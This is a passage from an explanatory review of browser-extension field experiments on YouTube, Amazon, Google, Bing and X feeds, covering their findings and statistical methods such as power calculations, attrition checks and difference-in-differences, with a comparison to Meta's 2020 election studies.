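Researchers can also add signals of interest. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, used sock puppets to test whether adding videos to an account's history would make YouTube's recommendations less one-sided. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, then ran a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users, alongside tests on 8,600 sock puppets. Their extension played videos from a politically balanced set of news channels in the background, so that YouTube would treat the participant as someone who watched news.

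News rose by 12.0 percentage points as a share of the videos YouTube recommended and by 16.3 points as a share of the videos people watched. People watched about one more news video on each day they used YouTube. Directly encouraging people to watch more news had no detectable effect. The background videos thus led YouTube to infer an interest in news that people had not shown and to recommend more news videos, and people watched some of them. But the extra news did not measurably change political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or affective polarization.

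*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares these results with those from users simulated by language models. When the researchers added news to the simulated feeds, its share of engagement rose by 6.6 or 11.0 points, depending on the amount added. The simulated and real results agree in direction, but this checks the simulation more than it replicates the experiment, because a replication would need new participants with real accounts.

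### Why long histories matter

The same signal can have very different effects on a new account and an old one. Suppose a platform estimated interest in news as the share of news in someone's history. Twenty news videos would raise that share from zero to 25% for a puppet that had watched 60 other videos, but only to 0.4% for a person who had watched 5,000. Real systems usually give recent activity more weight, so the gap should be smaller, but an auditor can't know how much smaller without testing old accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found some dependence on history in their bots, since YouTube's homepage took longer to adjust after a bot had watched 120 far-right videos than after 30.

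*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that YouTube's recommendations could depend on what people read on news websites as well as on their watch history, because many of those websites contain Google services. A real participant has years of such browsing history and adds to it during the study. If Nora marks angry videos "Not interested" but reads angry news columns online every morning, a test on her account includes both signals, while a new sock puppet would send only the "Not interested" clicks.

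### What the study leaves in the account

Reranking ends when a participant removes the extension, but anything she did in response stays in her history. Input-side experiments change that history on purpose. The news videos played in Yu and colleagues' study could keep influencing recommendations after the month ended, and a "See less" setting stays until someone reverses it. Mode switches also leave traces, such as the new accounts people followed in Gauthier and colleagues' study.

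These traces can also distort the experiment. If Nora spends her first week on For You and follows three activists, they will appear in her Following feed in the second week. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the timelines so that this carryover would not always favour the same one, but they acknowledge that it may still have affected their results. Assigning each participant to only one timeline avoids the problem but requires more participants.

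Researchers can log every signal the extension sends, then undo some of the changes by deleting the videos it played from the participant's watch history and restoring the original settings. They should not unfollow accounts for her, because she may want to keep them, but they can give her a list of those she added during the study. The platform may still not return to its earlier predictions, so the consent form should mention lasting changes to recommendations. At the end of the study, researchers should tell people in a placebo group that their feedback never reached the platform. Mozilla's control participants, for example, pressed a button that did nothing, so any who still want to be rid of the videos they rejected have to reject them again with YouTube's own controls.

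## Altering search and shopping results

Most of the feed experiments relied on people reporting how they felt. On shopping sites and search engines, an extension can also record which products, links or search engines people choose. This makes the method useful in competition disputes, which often depend on whether a platform steers people towards its own services. *An engine not a camera* (2024) uses the term "performative power" for a platform's ability to influence its users through its algorithms, and measures it by rearranging Google's results and comparing the clicks.

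### Hiding Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside those of independent sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than other companies', a practice called self-preferencing. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, used a browser extension to record search results and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products that shoppers would see as similar. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the same researchers then hid those brands to see what shoppers would do without them, which added the other half of a sociotechnical audit, the study of users' responses.

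For the second study, the researchers recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. It left Amazon's pages unchanged for the control group. For the second group, it removed products from 23 Amazon brands and any other products that Amazon labelled as its own, and later results moved up to fill the gaps. For the third group, it removed the same number of products at random. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether an effect comes from losing Amazon's brands or from having fewer products.

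Participants searched for six everyday items, such as batteries or paper towels, and added one of each to a wish list. To encourage realistic choices, the researchers bought one in three participants a product from their list and gave them the rest of $50 as a gift card. In all, 1,579 people completed the task.

| Products chosen | Control | Amazon brands hidden | Random products hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
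| Amazon brands | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of ratings | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |

A few people in the second group still chose Amazon's brands, which the extension left visible in places such as past orders. The others chose products with similar prices and star ratings, but far fewer people had rated them. This may mean the substitutes were worse, or only that Amazon had shown its own products to more people.

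Participants didn't search more or look at more product pages when Amazon's brands were hidden. Over the next eight weeks, with the brands still hidden, Amazon's share of their visits to shopping sites stayed at about 54%.

Hiding the brands changed only about eight choices in 100, so the substitutes may have been less similar than the averages suggest. The average price was nine cents lower than in the group that lost random products. If the changed choices account for the whole difference, the substitutes were about $1 cheaper on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $10 cheaper to $8 more expensive.

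### Would demoting the brands help shoppers?

To estimate what shoppers lost, Farronato and colleagues built a model of how people choose. In simplified form, it is:

value to the shopper = product features + brand − price − cost of a low position + random taste

Products near the top of a page may sell well because of their position or because they are better. The experiment helps separate these explanations, since products moved up whenever the extension hid something above them. The researchers estimate that about half of the relationship between position and value reflects quality they could not otherwise observe.

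The researchers then simulated removing Amazon's brands for everyone. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, fell by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. When they instead moved Amazon's brands down six places, enough to cancel the brands' advantage over similar-looking products, consumer surplus fell by 0.3%, about one cent per search. They conclude that banning self-preferencing may not help consumers, because some shoppers prefer Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

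The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the experiment's design might suggest, because no participant saw Amazon's brands moved down. The researchers also took the average price sensitivity from sellers' reported profit margins instead of estimating it from the experiment. The model's random taste term makes almost any product valuable to somebody, so removing products tends to lower consumer surplus in the model. Removing random products reduced it by 3.0%, more than half the loss from removing Amazon's brands. A fourth group, for whom the extension moved Amazon's brands down, would test demotion directly. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the research.

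### Paying Google users to try Bing

A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google argues that people use it because it is better, while its critics point to the contracts that make it the default. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with 1,461 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for two months in 2024. About 96% used Google at the start. The researchers guided participants through their browser settings, and the extension recorded which search engine they used afterwards.

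| Group of Google users | People | Treatment | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Instructions about bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | Choose a default search engine, without payment | 2.5% |
| Default Change | 136 | $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later reminder | 40% |
| Switch Bonus | 385 | $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose again | 22% |

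Another 674 people received the $10 offer for two weeks but saw an altered version of Bing. The remaining 65 participants were Bing users. The researchers asked half of them to choose a search engine and offered the other half $10 to try Google.

Comparing the groups helps separate several reasons for staying with Google. Hardly anyone in the Active Choice group moved to Bing, so few people can have wanted Bing but found switching too much trouble. The Switch Bonus group made the same unpaid choice after two weeks of using Bing, and 33% of those who had switched kept it. Using Bing had therefore made it more attractive to many of them.

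The Default Change group had also tried Bing, but nobody asked them to choose again. Their higher share of Bing use suggests that some stayed because they never got around to switching back. In an exit survey, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. Using the full model, the researchers estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine (confidence interval 20% to 41%).

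Part of the gap between 40% and 22% is due to more people accepting the shorter offer. Among those who accepted, Bing's share after two months was 46% in the Default Change group and about 35% in the Switch Bonus group. The groups also spent different amounts of time on Bing before the payments ended, so they differed in more than inattention.

The experiment does not separate habit from learning about quality, either of which could make Bing more attractive after two weeks. Among people in the Switch Bonus group who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their policy simulations give almost the same results under either explanation.

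In a more direct test of quality, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some participants. These participants clicked the top result less and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The drop was not statistically significant, although the true effect could be as large as nine points.

In the simulations, asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser raised Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser raised it by 39 points, but cost consumers $73 each a year because many were stuck with a search engine they disliked. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later cut Google's share by 15 points with almost no loss to consumers. Delaying the choice is sensible, given the finding that people need to try Bing before they can judge it. However, all the participants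 came from Prolific, and people who take surveys for money may respond more strongly to a $10 offer than the general public would.

### Removing Google's AI summaries

Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model from other websites. Publishers say these summaries take away their visitors. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 8% of users who saw a summary clicked on a traditional link, about half the rate among those who didn't (Fortune, 2025). But Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, where people would not have clicked on a link anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), another observational study, says it cannot make causal claims because the summaries were not assigned at random.

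Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to remove every AI Overview from 374 people's Google results and move the other results up. They compared this group with 396 people who used Google as usual. Each person took part for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension still recorded when Google had tried to show a summary, which happened in about 42% of searches, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

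| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplied a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google supplied no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When Google supplied a summary, showing it reduced these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. The second row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing in those searches. The small difference between the groups there was not statistically significant.

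An observational study of the first group alone would have found a gap of 0.25 clicks between searches with and without a summary, close to the experimental effect of 0.23. The observational studies may therefore have been roughly right, but without the experiment, nobody could have known how much of the gap was due to the questions people asked.

In a later account for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) cites the experiment as evidence for the competition authorities examining Google's AI search in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India. Her headline claim that the summaries "cut clicks 40%" applies only to searches where they appear. Across all searches, the figures in the table imply a fall of about 15%. That is still a large loss for a publisher that depends on Google, and it will grow if Google shows summaries more often.

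The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Summaries further down made no detectable difference, but Google chose where each summary appeared, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

Participants rated their search experience about the same with and without the summaries. Over 95% in each group noticed no change to Google or were unsure, so few could have tailored their ratings to what they thought the researchers wanted. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a second experiment, which Stephanie Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. According to their paper's title, it also found fewer referrals to publishers and no improvement in user experience.

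Agarwal and Sen sent a third group, of 295 people, to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. So many of them removed the extension or found ways around it that the researchers treat this group's results as exploratory. Those who remained clicked through to publishers much less than the control group, but they were probably the people who minded AI Mode least.

### When choices and ratings disagree

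Recording behaviour avoids some problems of self-report. Participants don't have to remember how many links they clicked or decide what "4 out of 5" means. Participants who want to please the researchers would also have to use a different search engine for two months, which takes more effort than ticking a different box.

But behaviour still needs interpretation, because it doesn't always change along with people's ratings. Reversing Bing's results lowered people's ratings without detectably changing which search engine they used, while removing AI Overviews changed their clicks but not their ratings. If Nora asks Google when the polls close and reads the answer in a summary, her search succeeds without a click if the summary is right, but the record looks the same if it is wrong. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of what users gain, although they are a good measure of what publishers lose.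 *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking test in which clicks increased but the estimated number of successful searches without a click fell.

AI Overviews may still be useful to the people who see them, despite the equal ratings. A summary might save Nora ten seconds on each search, which would hardly affect her answers to a survey two weeks later. The extension's timing records could help test this if the researchers also checked whether people found correct answers.

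### Why purchases need large samples

Purchases are much rarer than clicks, and most are unrelated to the intervention. Amazon's brands made up only 2.6% of the items that participants in the shopping study had bought beforehand. Judging by their order histories, the average participant would buy about 24 items on Amazon in eight weeks, fewer than one from an Amazon brand.

Farronato and colleagues therefore used wish lists in categories where Amazon's brands were common, making up 9.4% of choices in the control group. If hiding a brand changes the price of each affected purchase by the same amount, the average price changes 3.6 times as much when 9.4% of purchases are affected as when 2.6% are. Because the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a study of ordinary purchases would need about 13 times as many purchases, even if their prices varied no more than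 those on the wish lists.

However, participants had to choose something from Amazon for their wish lists, so the task could not show whether they would otherwise have bought nothing or gone to another shop. The researchers had to estimate this from the websites people visited afterwards.

A company that can experiment on its own users can get large samples more easily. *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its site search on 37,561 readers, according to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026).

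### If the rule applied to everyone

Hiding Amazon's batteries from a few hundred people gives Duracell no reason to change its prices. If a law removed them from the whole site, Duracell would lose a competitor and might charge more. Other companies might introduce cheap batteries, and Amazon might change its fees or its ranking. The experiment holds all of this constant, which makes the effect on shoppers easier to measure but leaves out much of what a regulator needs to know.

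Farronato and colleagues simulated the price changes and found an average increase of only 0.2%. They assumed that each seller sets the most profitable price, that Amazon keeps its present ranking system, and that no new products enter the market. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, a study by Long found that outside sellers price more aggressively when they get the top slots. If so, moving Amazon's brands down could lower prices, a benefit that Farronato and colleagues' demotion estimate may miss.

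Bing could also improve if it had more users, because it would collect more data on which results people click. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the experiment.

The same limit applies to AI Overviews. Removing them for 374 people did not give any publisher enough extra income to hire a reporter, but removing them for everyone might. A regulator could learn more about how businesses respond by introducing a rule in some countries or product categories first, then comparing prices and publishers' output there with those elsewhere.

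## Measuring how people respond and estimating the effect

The feed experiments changed people's feelings by only a few points on a 100-point scale. Whether researchers can detect such small changes depends on when they ask people how they feel, how they compare the groups and how many participants complete the study.

### Asking people while they browse

An in-feed survey places a short question among the posts in a participant's feed. The practical guide by Piccardi and colleagues traces the idea to psychology, where researchers prompt people during the day instead of relying on their memory of it. In the X experiment, the question had a yellow background and a slider from 0 to 100. Participants rated either how they felt about the other party "at the moment" or how strongly they felt one negative and one positive emotion. The slider started empty and showed no number, to avoid influencing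 the answer. After each answer, the extension waited at least ten minutes before repeating that type of question and halved the chance of another one that day. Participants answered about 25 to 28 questions each over ten days.

People may answer differently after a furious post than after a holiday photograph, so the question has to appear in the same place for both groups. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment with fewer hostile posts, the server picked a hostile post at random and reserved the next position for the question. Suppose X sent Nora posts A, B and C, and the server picked B. In the control group, she would see A, B, the question and then C. In the treated group, she would see A, the question and then C. In their other experiment, the server chose a random position, inserted a hostile post there only for the treated group, and put the question next. Because the two experiments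 placed the question by different rules, each needed its own control group.

This placement makes the comparison fair, but in the first experiment it meant that people in the control group always answered soon after a hostile post, and nobody got a question when the slate contained none. The five-point difference in anger therefore applies to moments when the slate contained hostile posts, and the difference over a whole evening's browsing was probably smaller.

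In-feed surveys also need participants to answer often. Stray and colleagues showed one question a week, on whichever platform the participant opened first. Their five reported questions drew about 10,800 answers, little more than one per participant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on feelings towards the other party, converted to a 100-point scale, runs from 14 degrees colder to 4 degrees warmer. That range includes every plausible effect, so the non-significant result is almost uninformative.

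### Asking them afterwards

Surveys before and after the intervention measure changes that last beyond people's immediate reactions. They can also cover more topics, although the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* acknowledges that people will answer only a limited number of questions.

The X experiment measured anger and sadness both ways. The final survey used a scale from 1 to 5, so the table shows its results multiplied by 25 to make the two measures roughly comparable. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

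| Effect on a 100-point scale | In the feed | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, fewer hostile posts | −5.1 | −3.0 (−6.5 to 0.5) |
| Sadness, fewer hostile posts | −3.7 | about 0 (−2.8 to 3.5) |
| Anger, more hostile posts | +5.1 | +0.3 (−3.8 to 4.3) |
| Sadness, more hostile posts | +4.4 | +1.5 (−2.5 to 5.5) |

None of the later effects is statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The evidence for this is mixed, because in the first and last rows the later interval includes the effect measured in the feed, so those effects may have lasted until the final survey.

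The questions also differed. In the feed, people rated how strongly they felt an emotion at that moment. In the final survey, they rated how often they had felt it while reading social media "last week", according to the data published by Piccardi and colleagues. If Nora's anger fell from 40 to 35 every evening, she might still answer "half the time" in both surveys. The warming towards the other party, however, appeared in both the feed ratings and the final survey.

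Some effects may appear only after weeks. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from some of their 664 participants for six weeks, then measured anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. Surprisingly, symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations and were still higher at a follow-up six weeks later. An in-feed question about anger would not have detected this increase. Participants also reported more loneliness, perhaps because the extension had removed posts by people they knew.

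### Recording what they do

Logging behaviour requires no answers from participants, but researchers still have to decide what to count. Stray and colleagues' extension checked every minute whether one of the three platforms was the active page and recorded each new post that appeared on screen. They combined the two signals into daily active time, which should stop an abandoned tab from counting as use. Piccardi and colleagues measured how long the X tab was in the foreground. Their participants averaged 43.8 minutes a day, compared with about three minutes on X in Stray and colleagues' larger study. Much of this gap probably comes from recruitment and instructions, since Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X daily and only on the web, but the two studies also defined time spent differently.

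A few heavy users can greatly raise the mean. The median time in the X experiment was 19.2 minutes, less than half the mean. Piccardi and colleagues therefore also used a test that compares the ranks of participants' times, so one person's ten-hour day has little effect on the result.

### The intention-to-treat effect

The simplest estimate of an intervention's effect is the intention-to-treat effect:

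effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the altered feed − average outcome of everyone assigned to the control feed

People stay in their assigned group for this calculation even if they switch the extension off or never see the altered feed. Those who switch it off may be the ones who disliked the altered feed. If researchers left them out, they would be comparing a selected group with an unselected one, and randomization would no longer make the groups alike.

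Suppose 20% of the treated group removes the extension on the first day, and the altered feed warms the others' feelings by 2.5 degrees. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 degrees. Dividing it by 0.8 recovers the 2.5 degrees if those who left were unaffected. The 2-degree figure is useful for deciding whether to offer the extension, while the 2.5-degree figure is the feed's effect on people who see it.

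Researchers can seldom calculate the effect for everyone they assigned, because some people never answer the final survey. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues assigned about 995 people to the treatment or control group, and 727 finished. Their main estimate, a warming of 2.11 degrees, covers only the 622 who had also answered an in-feed question about the other party. The estimate for all 727 is 1.87 degrees (confidence interval 0.05 to 3.69). This is closer to a true intention-to-treat effect, because the contents of a feed could affect who answers a question in it.

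### Difference-in-differences

Even with random assignment, one group may start out slightly warmer than the other. A difference-in-differences estimate corrects for this by comparing how much each group changes. Suppose researchers measure warmth towards the other party before and during an election campaign:

| Average warmth | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered feed | 30 | 29 | −1 |
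| Control feed | 31 | 28 | −3 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The altered feed made people 2 degrees warmer than they would otherwise have been. If we looked only at the treated group, we would think the feed had made people colder. Comparing the groups only during the campaign would show only 1 degree of this effect, because the treated group started 1 degree lower.

Stray and colleagues used a regression that makes the same comparison across three surveys:

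Y = user effect + period effect + β × treated + error

- Y is one person's answer in one survey.
- The user effect is that person's usual level, which absorbs lasting traits such as age, party and temperament.
- The period effect is the change common to everyone at the time of that survey, such as the campaign's 3-degree chill.
- "Treated" is 1 if the person's feed had already changed by then and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the altered feed.
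- The error is whatever remains, such as a bad day at work.

If Nora's user effect is 20 and she gets the altered feed, the model predicts 20 − 3 + 2 = 19 during the campaign. If she answers 22, her error is 3.

The method assumes that, without the intervention, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable, though it is often doubtful outside an experiment.

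Piccardi and colleagues used a similar method, predicting each person's final answer from their assigned group, first answer and recruitment platform. In the experiment with fewer hostile posts, each extra degree of warmth in the first answer predicted an extra 0.81 degrees in the final answer. Difference-in-differences in effect fixes that number at 1, but calculating it from the data usually gives a more precise estimate of the treatment effect.

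### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power with the usual 5% test, two equal groups each need about

n = 16 / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 from the chance variation in both groups. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

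Stray and colleagues reported that polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size from a final survey alone would take about 22,000 people per group (16 / 0.027²).

A baseline survey reduces the required sample size because much of the variation between people existed before the study. If r is the correlation between people's first and last answers, using the first answer as a predictor multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². Difference-in-differences with one survey before and one after multiplies it by 2(1 − r) instead.

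| Correlation between surveys | Baseline as a predictor | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20,000 | 30,700 |
| 0.5 | 16,500 | 21,900 |
| 0.8 | 7,900 | 8,800 |
| 0.9 | 4,200 | 4,400 |

The 0.81 in the X experiment suggests a correlation of about 0.8, which would reduce the required sample size by almost two thirds. The correlation would probably be lower over several months. If it fell below 0.5, subtracting the first answer would add more noise than it removed.

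Using a baseline made the estimate in the mental health study more precise. The study's standard error, the typical chance variation in an estimate, was 0.05 standard deviations. Without a baseline, 664 people in two equal groups would give a standard error of about 0.078, and reaching 0.05 would have taken more than twice as many people.

The effect of 0.027 is probably too low for these formulas, because the researchers seem to have averaged the standardized answers without rescaling the result. The thermometer gap between the parties fell by 0.042 standard deviations, and the gap in comfort with friends from each party fell by 0.034, so an index that averages the two should fall by at least 0.038 of its own standard deviation. With an effect of 0.038, a study without a baseline would need about 11,000 people per group instead of 22,000.

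Power calculations made before a study can also be too optimistic. Piccardi and colleagues used a 70-person pilot to choose a sample size that they expected to give 95% power to detect a 2-degree change. The final confidence intervals imply that power for the main survey was only about 50% in one experiment and 40% in the other. When a low-powered study reaches significance, it tends to exaggerate the effect, because smaller estimates would not have passed the test. There is therefore good reason to expect a repeat of the X experiment to find a change of less than two degrees.

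### When most of the use happens on a phone

Suppose a reranked feed would raise Nora's rating on a feeling thermometer by 2 degrees if it applied to all her use of the platform, but only 30% of that use is in the browser. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the measured effect will be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 degrees. Detecting this smaller effect with the same statistical power requires about 11 times as many people, because the required sample size scales with the inverse square of the effect (1 / 0.3² ≈ 11).

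Reversing the calculation, by dividing a measured effect by 0.3, would turn the 1.5-degree fall in the gap between the parties in the three-platform study into 5 degrees. Stray and colleagues say that their inability to change phone feeds biased the effect downwards. But dividing by 0.3 also enlarges the uncertainty, and the effect may not be proportional to the dose.

The first few hostile posts of the day may do most of the harm. Removing 30% of all hostile posts would then do very little, and the full effect would be larger than the division suggests. Participants might also move to their phones if the browser feed becomes dull, although Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no such shift in the mental health study. The platform might also respond to Nora's calmer behaviour in the browser by showing her fewer hostile posts on her phone, and the intervention would then affect more than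 30% of her use.

Researchers can test whether an effect is proportional to the dose by randomly giving some participants half the dose, for example by reranking every second slate. A weaker test is whether effects are larger among people who do more of their browsing on a computer. Stray and colleagues asked participants what share of their use of each platform was on a computer, so their data could be used for this test. But people who mostly use computers may respond differently for other reasons.

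### Who leaves, and when

Attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, is most likely to bias the estimated effect when it differs between the groups. If the angriest people find a calmer feed boring and leave the study, the average feelings in their group will look warmer even if nobody's feelings have changed.

A first check compares the share of each group that finishes. In the three-platform study, 53.4% of the control group answered at least one later survey, and the figure for the treated groups was 0.3 percentage points higher. The confidence interval includes differences of up to about 2.7 points. A difference that large would mean that roughly 5% of the treated respondents had no counterparts in the control group. Those people could account for the whole 1.5-degree result only if the gap between the parties narrowed by about 30 degrees more among them than among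 everyone else. Unequal dropout rates alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Even when both groups drop out at the same rate, different kinds of people may be leaving, such as angry people in one group and busy people in the other. A second check therefore tests whether traits measured at the start predict dropout differently in each group. Piccardi and colleagues did both checks by randomly reassigning the group labels 10,000 times and counting how often the difference was as large as the real one. In the two experiments, the probabilities were 0.38 and 0.92 for dropout rates, and 0.34 and 0.72 for the kinds of people who left. None of these suggests a problem, but the checks can't cover unmeasured traits.

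The timing of exclusions also matters. Stray and colleagues dropped everyone who removed the extension within a week, nearly half of those who had installed it. This could not bias the comparison, because reranking did not begin for at least two weeks. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who had loaded the feed fewer than ten times over the ten days. Seven of those days came after the feeds changed, so the intervention could in principle have affected who qualified.

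Weighting can also correct for some differences between those who answer and those who don't. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that weighting barely changed their result.

### Guessing the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Repeated questions about the other party are a strong hint, but both groups receive them. Demand effects therefore bias the comparison between groups mainly if participants can tell which group they are in.

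The X experiment offers good evidence against a large demand effect, since 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact from the extension and their comments did not reveal which group they were in. But the researchers asked participants about their experience of X, not what they thought the study was about, and someone could have guessed the purpose without noticing a change.

In the mental health study, treated participants were no more likely than the others to report changes in their social media experience. Anyone who did guess that the extension was hiding toxic posts would presumably have expected to feel better, yet symptoms got worse. The study also included a control group that had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Symptoms rose by 0.20 standard deviations relative to that group, so hiding posts in general doesn't explain the result.

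### When groups start on different dates

A simple difference-in-differences regression can give wrong estimates when groups start the intervention at different times. Suppose an altered feed adds a minute to daily use in its first month and another minute in its second. Group A starts in September and group B in October. During October, both groups' daily use rises by a minute. If the regression uses A as a comparison for B, it subtracts A's increase from B's and estimates an effect of zero instead of one minute.

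The solution is to compare each treated group, over the same dates, with people whose feeds have not changed. For each ranker, Stray and colleagues gave the control group an imaginary start date matching the treated group's. They handled the dates less well in their combined analysis of all five rankers, which is probably why its results for time spent seem to describe only the two bridging rankers.

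Everyone answered the later surveys at about the same time, which avoids much of this problem but mixes different lengths of exposure. By the survey before the election, the bridging rankers had been running for more than seven weeks. The other three rankers had run for about three weeks on X and Reddit and eight days on Facebook. Because β averages the results of the two later surveys, it does not measure the effect of six months of exposure.

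### Many outcomes and pooled groups

Researchers who test many outcomes can limit false positives by naming the main ones in advance and applying a stricter standard to each. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) listed ten primary outcomes on a public registry before any feeds changed in the three-platform study, though the entry leaves the smallest detectable effect blank.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten outcomes, each p-value must be 0.5% or lower. The decline in people's experiences of social media meets this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.2%, but the fall in polarization, at about 2%, does not. The correction is strict, especially when outcomes are related, but the study's evidence that the rankers made people's experiences slightly worse is clearly stronger than its evidence that they reduced polarization.

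Registration also lets readers check which result the researchers planned to emphasize. The registered measure of active time was the total across all three platforms. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level. The significant rise on X and falls on Facebook and Reddit came from a planned breakdown by platform.

Piccardi and colleagues corrected their secondary outcomes, including emotions, to limit the expected share of false positives among significant results. They did not correct their main outcomes. The changes in anger and sadness in the feed remained significant after the correction.

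Pooling several treated groups makes an estimate more precise. In the three-platform study, the standard error for polarization was 0.012 for all five rankers together and 0.017 to 0.019 for each one separately. But the pooled estimate averages over different rankers, so it may not match the effect of any one of them. If one ranker increases time spent on X by half a minute and another reduces it by half a minute, the average effect is zero even though both changed people's behaviour.

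### Contact between participants

All these estimates assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else in the study. Suppose Nora gets a calmer feed and her brother is in the control group. If she starts posting more calmly, his feed gets calmer too, and the measured difference between them shrinks. If she tells him that her feed has changed, he may start looking for changes in his own.

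With fewer than 10,000 participants scattered across the United States, such contact is probably rare. It is more likely when volunteers recruit their friends or when two people use the same computer. Stray and colleagues asked in their baseline survey whether participants shared a desktop. Researchers can repeat the analysis without participants who share one, or assign whole households to the same group. The second option prevents contact within a household from blurring the comparison, but it requires more people because members of a household tend to resemble each other.

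## How the findings compare with laboratory, sock-puppet and platform-run studies

In the browser experiments, changing the posts in people's feeds shifted their feelings about political opponents by a degree or two. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had earlier run much larger experiments and found no detectable change in political attitudes. The two sets of experiments changed different things for different people, so their results may not conflict.

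### Three months inside Facebook and Instagram

The Meta experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds and changed the feeds on its own servers, so the changes reached phones as well as computers.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to see the newest posts first or keep the usual ranking from September 24 to December 23. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Uncivil content in their Facebook feeds fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Affective polarization, opinions on issues, political knowledge and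 turnout did not change significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become less polarized when they see fewer posts from like-minded sources. Over the same three months, the researchers moved down all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a participant's political leaning, including non-political posts. A Facebook classifier estimated these leanings. The researchers made the change as strong as they could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty. The final sample had 23,377 Facebook users.

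| Source of the posts people saw | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposed | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposed | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Treated participants saw fewer like-minded posts, but were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see. None of the eight main attitudes changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. None of the 272 estimates of effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, was significant.

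Nyhan and colleagues suggest several explanations. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people are hard to persuade during a heated campaign. Seeing more like-minded content might also increase polarization more than seeing less reduces it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test an increase.

Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news users saw but did not detectably change polarization. In a separate experiment, a random subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, with almost no effect on affective polarization. This suggests that reordering posts for six weeks may not do much either, although deactivation removes calming posts along with infuriating ones, and their effects could cancel out.

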